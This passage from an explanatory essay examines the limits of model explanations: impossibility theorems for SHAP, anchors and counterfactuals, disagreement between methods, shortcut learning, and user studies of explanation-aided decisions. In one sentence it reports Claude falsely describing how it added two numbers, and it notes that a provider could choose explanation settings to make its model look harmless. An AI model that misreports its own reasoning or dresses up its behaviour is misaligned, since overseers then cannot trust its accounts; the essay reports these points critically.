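| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its gradient, or a polynomial | differentiable, with limits on its gradient and on how fast the gradient changes, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP, with features varied independently | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a tree no deeper than a known limit |
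| Anchor with a precision between 0 and 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree no deeper than a known limit |
| Anchor with a precision of exactly 1 | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | a tree no deeper than a known limit, or a function whose output changes no faster than a known rate, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's output |
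| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The proof for SHAP shows how a model can match an explanation and still do anything elsewhere. Suppose the applicant has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £4,000. The SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people, real or invented, who have exactly that income or exactly that debt. When features vary continuously, a random sample will contain no such people. A skeptic can therefore build a different tree in three steps:

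1. Choose any outputs for the sampled people that some tree could give them.
2. Add branches to the real tree that put each sampled person in a tiny box with the chosen output. Make the boxes small enough to contain nobody with the applicant's exact income or debt.
3. These boxes may change the average output slightly, so adjust the outputs in some other region to bring it back.

The new tree gives the applicant the same SHAP values as the real one, but it treats the sampled people however the skeptic likes.

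This argument fails for the loan model because six of the seven other kinds of applicant share at least one feature value with the refused one. Real credit data mix yes/no features with continuous ones, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. But if two features are so correlated that they always have equal values, SHAP can be uninformative even for some very simple models, because its scores depend on combinations of values that never occur.

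Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap. This is a problem for auditors who average many people's SHAP values to describe a whole model.

"Uninformative" in its ordinary sense is still too strong a word for what the theorems prove. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative in the theorems' sense because a skeptic who knows the sample can build a model whose exceptions are exactly the people in it. But the lender chose its model without knowing who would apply next, so a randomly drawn applicant whom the anchor covers has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. SHAP values also reveal a statistic, the model's average output. A gradient, or a counterfactual that may not be the nearest, provides no such statistics. Günther and colleagues leave the question of when many explanations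 would make some models improbable, rather than impossible, for later research.

### Adding a guarantee of simplicity

Explanations become informative when the recipient also knows that the model is simple in some respect. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a person who earns £30,000 learns that they would have received the loan with £45,000. This alone doesn't rule out that the model refuses everyone who earns £46,000. The lender could add that the output at £45,000 was 0.2, that any output above 0 means approval, and that the output never changes by more than 0.1 per £1,000 of income. The applicant could then be sure of approval at any income between £43,000 and £47,000, if nothing else changes. If the output had been 0.01, the range would extend only £100 either side of £45,000, so the lender has to report the output too.

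An applicant who is guaranteed that the counterfactual is the nearest one learns that any smaller change would have failed, but not what would happen at £50,000. Most search programs can't provide even this guarantee, because they find a nearby counterfactual without proving that no nearer one exists.

A guarantee can also make one explanation more valuable and another redundant. Suppose the lender promises that low debt, a high income and a stable job never count against anyone. Only 20 of the 256 possible loan models are consistent with this promise, and 14 of those refuse this applicant. The anchor now adds nothing, because any of those 14 models would also refuse the same person with high debt. The counterfactual becomes more informative, because if a stable job is enough for approval, so is a stable job with a high income. The applicant now knows the decision for four kinds of people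 instead of two.

The guarantee has to be strict to be very useful. The proof for trees of limited depth uses a sample large enough to fill every branch. A tree three questions deep has 8 branches, and one twenty questions deep has over a million. A guarantee that covers only cases close to the one being explained can also be enough. Günther and colleagues show that, for any model with a continuous, bounded gradient, the gradient is informative if the provider guarantees a limit on how much it changes within a stated distance of the applicant.

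Jessica Hullman, writing about a 2023 talk by von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, concluded that explanation methods come with useful guarantees only in simple settings, where people hardly need them. This is a fair objection to guarantees of depth, because a lender with a three-question tree could publish the tree instead. It is less convincing for guarantees of smoothness, because a neural network can have millions of parameters that nobody can read and still have a proven limit on how fast its output changes. The developer has to prove that limit from the network's construction, since testing many incomes could miss a sudden jump between two of them.

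### Scores and the effects of changes

A positive SHAP score for income can be no better than a guess at whether earning more would help, although people often read it as a sign that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this limit applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case, have these properties.

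Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant 0.5, when its average output is 0.3. Completeness requires income's score to be the difference, +0.2, whether the output rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's present salary. More generally, any score can occur with any model behavior near the applicant, because the score also depends on the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's.

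Now suppose someone uses the score to test whether a model has a certain behavior. Let sensitivity be the chance that the test detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity the chance that it raises no alarm when it is absent, each for the least favorable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1. The theorem requires that the baseline include cases outside the neighborhood of interest and that the class of possible models be rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case where researchers made the kind of inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. In research on cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

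Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections, because a theorem about the least favorable model might not matter for the networks people train. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then checked these judgments by changing the feature by up to a tenth of its range and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better than that on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

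Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model enough times to answer it. If the output can change no faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ of the case will detect a change of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when one feature varies by 5%. The number grows quickly when features vary together, to about 20,000 for ten features. This method needs a guarantee of smoothness too, since L has to come from somewhere.

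But smoothness doesn't make SHAP scores safe to read. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models, including one whose output changes at a limited rate, in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of zero. This can happen in a small invented model that gives 0 to everyone with low debt, 1 to people with high debt and no stable job, and −3 to people with high debt and a stable job. Consider someone with low debt and no stable job. Low debt alone guarantees an output of 0, yet its SHAP score is 0, because its effect is +1/2 if one considers debt first and −1/2 if one considers the job first. The lack of a stable job gets +1/2, although changing it would not change the output. This model is a tree with only two questions, so its SHAP values can be informative in Günther and colleagues' sense and still mislead anyone who takes a larger score to mean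 that a feature matters more.

### When methods disagree

Users often discover a problem when two explanations of the same decision conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They minded when the methods disagreed about which features were most important, their order, or whether a feature counted for or against the decision, but not when only the sizes of the scores differed.

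Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. One is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, equal-weight LIME ranks debt first, while SHAP's top two features are income and job. The two explanations share one of their top two features, so their feature agreement for k = 2 is 1/2.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which five of the seven features mattered most, but this is a weak test because two random choices of five would share 71% of their features on average. Disagreement was worse for a news classifier, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one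 in ten of the top 11 words. For images, the result depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of them, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a familiar method, or said they didn't know what to do. A provider can exploit this by choosing the explanation method and settings that make its model look harmless.

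Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that the question of which method is correct is usually badly posed, because the two methods measure different things. The paper traces many conflicts to choices such as the baseline and the size of the neighborhood, and proposes a ten-item checklist so that researchers report those choices. This explains why LIME and SHAP disagree about the loan model, but it doesn't help a data scientist who reads both charts as lists of what mattered most.

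LIME and SHAP use random sampling, which can change their scores for the same decision from one run to the next. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation, then tested the effect of grouping numerical values into ranges. The grouping reversed at most 5.8% of decisions but materially changed most people's SHAP scores. It changed SHAP's score for age by more than the random variation in all six conditions tested, but LIME's in only two. The order of the features hardly changed, so a user who looked only at the ranking would have noticed little.

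Explanations can also conflict when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) found that rankings of features for a whole model were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. When two features are closely correlated, training may rely on either one, and a different random starting point can reverse their order, so no single ranking can match both versions of the model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and shows interchangeable features as roughly tied. The average describes what such models have in common, which may be what a scientist studying the data wants, but it could be wrong about the one model used to refuse the applicant.

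*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Two methods can agree even when neither is informative, so this agreement is reassuring only if the training also made the model simpler.

### Whether real models are as bad as the worst case

Defenders of local explanations can reply that people often use them without needing a guarantee. Günther and colleagues accept this for exploring data and debugging code, where a developer can quickly check whether an explanation is misleading. The reply works only for people who can run the model again. An applicant who spends a year finding a stable job because of an explanation is also testing it, but loses far more time than the developer if it is wrong.

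An explanation can fail even for a model with nothing as absurd as tiny boxes around particular people. This matters because defenders can also object that the theorems allow for absurd models that nobody would train. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may wiggle. Gradients are uninformative for these functions because the slope at one point may belong to a wiggle. A method that uses a wider range would work better. If the wiggles never exceed 0.01 and the line rises by 0.5 over the range, comparing the two ends gives the line's slope to within 4%.

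The evidence on real models is mixed. LIME and gradients did well on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular datasets, and the researchers suspect this was because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. But SHAP performed close to random guessing on many of the same networks, so that kind of simplicity was not enough for it to do well. Günther and colleagues illustrate a random forest whose decision changes a very short distance from a counterfactual, but we can't tell from one illustration how common this is.

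A lender could measure how much counterfactual explanations reveal about its own model. It would draw several hundred refused applicants at random and find, for each, a change that would have led to approval, such as a new job. It would then vary the other features by amounts common among real applicants, such as a slightly larger debt, rerun the model, and count how often the approval still held. It would also need to test how well someone could predict the same results from the original refusals alone, since an explanation deserves credit only for what it adds. If the approvals held in 99% of trials and predictions without the explanations were right in 70%, the model would be simple enough for applicants to rely on its counterfactuals when their circumstances change by amounts like those tested. If the approvals held in only 75%, the lender would have to warn applicants that a small change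 in their debt could still lead to refusal, even with a new job.

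## Whether a rule learned from a model holds in the world

Suppose the lender's tests confirm that a stable job would have changed the decision for a refused applicant. That is a fact about the model. Even if the explanation describes the model perfectly, borrowers with stable jobs might not be more likely to repay.

Scientists face this problem when they train a model on data about patients or judges to learn about those people. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations won't solve it. They use "reliability" to mean how well a model's predictions match real outcomes and "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches the model, and neither measures whether the model works the way the world does.

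### The rule about asthma

In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program learned readable if-then rules, including the one from the first section, that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatics had done better because they usually got intensive care, as Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015. A neural network made more accurate predictions from the same records, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned.

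The rule was wrong as a guide to treatment, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that with ordinary care pneumonia would kill 16% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatics' risk to 8%. The records would then show a death rate of 8% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients, and the rule would keep predicting correctly as long as hospitals treated everyone as before. But a hospital that relied on the rule and gave asthmatics ordinary care would double their death rate from 8% to 16%.

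Testing the rule on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because they would have been treated the same way as the earlier patients. A better test compares asthmatics with non-asthmatics who received the same treatment. If asthma protected people, the asthmatics would still die less often, but in the invented example they die more often. This comparison could still mislead, because the few asthmatics who got ordinary care may have had unusually mild asthma.

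Doctors noticed the problem because they could read the rule, but this did not make the rule any truer. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in an additive model, where a doctor could see the asthma term and remove it.

### A marker instead of the disease

Oh and Jin describe how DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images that the researchers had held back from training. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, picked out areas of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side.

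Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, as snow accompanied the wolves. If the networks had been detecting the disease, they would have done about as well at the new hospitals, and swapping the markers would have mattered no more than swapping any other patch. The saliency maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs, so the researchers could recognize the shortcut only because they knew that a marker isn't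 a symptom.

### Why higher scores don't settle the question

A shortcut can also go undetected in tests at new hospitals. Suppose sick patients tend to hold a different posture during an X-ray at every hospital the researchers can reach. One network detects the disease and another detects the posture. They make the same predictions about every available patient, so they get the same score in every test. A faithful explanation would show which network uses posture, but not whether posture is a sign of the disease or merely goes along with it. Common sense may answer that question for posture, but it helps much less with an unfamiliar pattern in DNA.

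A single patient who was ill but held the posture of a healthy person would be enough to tell the two networks apart. If no such patient turns up, Oh and Jin suggest that researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or find a ward where everyone has to hold the same posture. Both approaches require knowledge about the disease or about X-rays that can't come from the model or the explanation.

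Testing at other hospitals is still worthwhile. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a feature is a real sign of disease, a 50% chance that it is a shortcut that would fail elsewhere, and a 20% chance that it is a shortcut that would hold everywhere. If the model then does well elsewhere, the second possibility is ruled out, and the chance that the feature is real doubles to 60%. Further successes at other hospitals would leave it at 60%, because both remaining possibilities predict them.

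Even a model with no shortcuts and no errors can work differently from the thing it predicts. A bank might have two loan officers. One approves applicants with low debt and a high income, the other approves those with low debt and a stable job, and the bank lends if either approves. A researcher trains a network to predict the bank's decisions, and it learns the loan model's rule, with a single step that checks for a high income or a stable job. The network is right about every applicant. The researcher traces its circuit correctly, but wrongly concludes that somebody at the bank checks whether applicants have a high income or a stable job, whatever their debt. Another researcher, whose network happened to learn the two officers' separate rules, would reach the right conclusion from equally good evidence. Oh and Jin would say that the second researcher was lucky and doesn't know how the bank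 works. To find out, either researcher could check which loans the bank refuses when one officer is away.

A developer could instead build the network with two parts, one for each officer. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of the network might then describe the bank, but the developer would need to know about the officers beforehand. The network could still do each officer's job differently from how the officer does it.

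The argument applies to readable models and traced circuits as well as LIME and SHAP, since even a perfectly faithful account of a model describes only the model. It still allows the weaker claim that an explanation suggests how the world might work. Oh and Jin add that even this claim requires some outside support, such as an existing theory or a way to test what the explanation suggests.

### Evidence for the link

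In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan had already argued that the evidence connecting a model to the world matters more than whether people can see inside the model. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Her first example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, which involves no neural network. Schelling moved two kinds of coin around the board, moving a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbors were of the other kind, and the board ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they had divided any real one. Many years later, researchers found some limited evidence that they do. People learned more about segregation from that evidence than they would have from studying the coins more closely.

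Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and extensive medical evidence already links a mole's appearance to cancer. Another predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. Its developers suspected that it did badly on one form of diabetes because doctors order the test for it so routinely that a record of the test reveals little about who is ill. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than disease. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they acknowledged that it relied partly on grooming and how people pose. Sullivan argues that the melanoma network provides the most understanding and the dating-site network the least, and that opacity can't explain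 the difference because it is the same in all three.

The comparison shows that opacity isn't the only obstacle, but opacity may still matter. A doctor can learn little from a melanoma network that nobody has interpreted, except that appearance predicts cancer, which doctors already knew. If the network has found a new visual pattern, somebody has to extract and describe it before anyone can collect evidence about it. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of what a model uses, for instance from saliency maps, to rule out obvious shortcuts.

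*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had earlier given explanations a larger role. It argued that they can produce scientific knowledge as part of a cycle, in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis, researchers test it, and the result guides the next explanation. Its main example was a study in which Klein and colleagues trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. The best model relied on nerves and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, but not on beta cells, which are central to the usual account of the disease. The explanations also drew attention to fat cells. Klein and colleagues measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters of cells that make hormones, and found it significantly shorter in people with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

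That measurement is evidence about tissue, and it would hold even if the model turned out to be useless. If the difference had disappeared after adjusting for body mass, the explanation would have led only to the fact that heavier people have more fat. Klein and colleagues also suggest that the fat cells affect the islets by releasing substances nearby. Measuring distances can't establish this, so it remains a hypothesis. Oh says in both papers that the test has to come from outside the model, but is much stricter in the later one about what anyone may conclude before the test.

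### What a judge's decision has to do with a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a black box to learn something new about judges. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions from mug shots alone. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

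Race, age, sex, skin color and facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else it used, the researchers followed these steps:

1. They altered synthetic faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. This gave them pairs of similar faces with different predictions.
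2. They paid online participants to guess which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them whether they were right. Accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%.
3. They asked the participants to describe the difference. Many named the same thing, how well-groomed the person looked.
4. They had other people rate real mug shots for grooming, and compared the ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
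5. They made new pairs that did not differ in grooming and repeated the process. This time participants named a heavy or wide face.

The researchers deliberately did not name the features themselves. Someone who looks at altered faces for long enough may see whatever they expect, so agreement among strangers is better evidence.

The fourth step showed that a pattern guessed from the network also held in judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the gap was 7 points. With about 2,400 defendants in each quarter, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 1.2 points. If the ratings had matched the network's predictions but not the judges' decisions, the researchers would have learned only about their network. They had also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal accepted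 the paper, and the core findings held in those cases too. A gap near zero there would have meant that the original result was an accident of the data.

It is less certain that grooming causes judges to release people. Judges may respond to something else about defendants who look tidy, although Ludwig and Mullainathan found that grooming was not simply a sign of wealth, mental health or drug use. In an experiment, they asked people to act as judges and randomly altered the faces in the case files. The participants were more likely to jail defendants with less well-groomed or less heavy faces. This is good evidence that these features affect decisions, but only the decisions of people acting as judges. A jail could test real judges by offering a shower, a comb and clean clothes to randomly chosen defendants before their hearings. If judges jailed these defendants as often as the others, grooming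 would probably not be the cause.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack.

In any position, a layer of AlphaZero's network holds a list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. They then looked for a short list of weights, v, that satisfied

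v · z(preferred moves) > v · z(worse moves)

at each step, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. Each v is a candidate concept, and the positions that satisfy its inequalities serve as examples of it.

The researchers tried to teach the candidate concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and discarded 97.6% of them at this stage. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent those concepts better than human games did.

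In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. The sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move, which had weakened the position of Black's king.

In the teaching experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

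Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The improvement is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

The grandmasters were tested on new puzzles, so remembering AlphaZero's earlier solutions wouldn't be enough to solve them. If they had done no better, the concepts might still have been real inside AlphaZero, but nobody would have shown that people could learn them. The grandmasters might also have improved just because seeing a few of AlphaZero's solutions made them look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the weaker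 version of AlphaZero, examples of a concept helped significantly more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. If grandmasters who studied random positions improved just as much, the improvement couldn't be attributed to the specific concepts.

The scoring also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it. AlphaZero's strength makes this reasonable, but playing the positions out against another strong program would show whether the new moves lead to better results.

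### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The hardest cases are those where nobody knows beforehand what a sensible answer would look like. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers found that nine internal features accounted for most of the model's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. They had expected the model to rely on methylation, a kind of chemical mark that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

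The researchers then set Pleiades aside and built a simple logistic regression that used only fragment lengths. They started with 2,478 measurements and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently when they resampled the training data, which came from 81 people. They tested the result on 25 people from a separate study, and did the same with the kinds of measurement that earlier research had used:

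| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the middle two rows show roughly what failure would have looked like. Fragment length passed narrowly, because its interval starts just above 0.5. The intervals also overlap widely, so this sample of 25 people is too small to show that fragment length is really better than methylation.

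The test on new patients added to what was known about Pleiades by giving modest evidence that fragment length can help identify people with Alzheimer's. It did not show that the disease changes the fragments. Goodfire says that length may be correlated with something else, such as a difference in how the samples were collected. If both studies shared that difference, a rule based on it would pass the test, as the posture shortcut would. Goodfire also found that the final classifier could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), and takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a pattern caused by a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably be absent from the Parkinson's data too.

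Goodfire presents the work as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first, and says that validation on larger groups is under way. The most informative study would collect, store and sequence blood from people with and without Alzheimer's in the same way, without telling the laboratory who has the disease. If the difference in fragment length disappears in that study, Pleiades probably learned from differences in how the original samples were handled.

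## Whether explanations help people decide

Loan officers, doctors and judges often see a model's recommendation and then make the decision themselves. An explanation can describe the model correctly without helping them decide. Suppose a loan officer knows the loan model's whole rule and can predict its decision about anyone. The refused applicant, who has low debt, a low income and no stable job, brings in a signed contract for a permanent job that isn't in the records yet. The officer knows the model would refuse, but still has to judge whether to overrule it. An officer who trusted the model completely might never look at the contract.

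Researchers separately measure how explanations affect trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) sorted 97 user studies by these measures in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. An explanation can improve one of them and leave the others unchanged or worse.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

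Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. In the first two experiments, people who could see the two-feature formula guessed best. Those who could see the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Seeing a model's formula apparently helps people predict its output only if the formula is short.

More recent work suggests that the form of the explanation should suit the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people use a decision tree, a list of weights, or both to predict a neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms. The weights helped most with the wines, where the features' effects roughly add up, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where they don't. People also found the tree harder to recall than to read, which made their predictions significantly less accurate. Since people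 are supposed to apply a rule of thumb unaided, a test that leaves the rule on the screen will overstate how well they can use it.

The older evidence on language models was discouraging. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 some of a smaller model's answers, with explanations, and asked it to predict the smaller model's answers to new questions. On average, no explanation method improved GPT-4's predictions compared with showing it the answers alone.

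Two studies from 2026 found that explanations help with prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict how another model would answer a changed version of a question, given its answer to the original. One original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the changed version was about a sports car. Predictions were more accurate when the model's explanation of its first answer was also shown. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two language models making predictions and by about 15 for the stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers helped another model predict its behavior.

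These results don't contradict the earlier one, because the tasks were different. Hong and Roth's judges saw an explanation of nearly the same question, while GPT-4 had to generalize from explanations of other questions. An explanation of a factual answer can also help by teaching the judge facts about the subject. Mills and colleagues ruled this out by choosing questions with no objective answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations contained information an outside observer couldn't supply, which is evidence that teaching facts isn't the only way explanations help.

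Predicting a model's answer is a weak test of whether an explanation describes how the model reached it. Claude's false claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would have passed, because that method also gives 95.

### Knowing when to overrule it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not predict whether understanding a model would make people better at correcting its mistakes or make them follow it more closely. They tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual the combination was, so its predicted price was much too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't.

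The later experiments suggest that people who saw the formula had overlooked the bathrooms because they were concentrating on the coefficients. When participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

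Apartment buyers on a crowdsourcing site are not experts, but a study of clinicians had a similar result. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* covers this randomized study, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw advice from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and about half of them also saw image-based explanations of the advice:

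| Source of advice | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't show that the explanations were useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

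Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

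### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

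In one experiment in the analysis, which involved judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations will be least useful to people who know too little to check them, who are often the people who most need help.

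The result about explanations is weaker than it looks, because experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in many other ways. In a meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues tested more directly whether adding explanations helps more than showing the AI's prediction alone, and found no additional benefit. Both analyses mostly predate explanations written by capable language models.

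### Better judgment or more obedience

The newer explanations are fluent, and people follow them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's verdict along with photographs and specifications, and half also saw the model's reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was correct for exactly 75% of them.

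The reasons improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, about three percentage points. When the AI was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with reasons and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overruled it 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

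For a yes-or-no decision, the effect on accuracy is

a × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in following wrong advice)

where a is the share of the advice that is right. Here it is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice four points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by two points if the AI is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by two points if it is right 25% of the time. An AI that is usually right can be wrong that often about one kind of patient or applicant, and the same explanation would then help people on average and harm that group.

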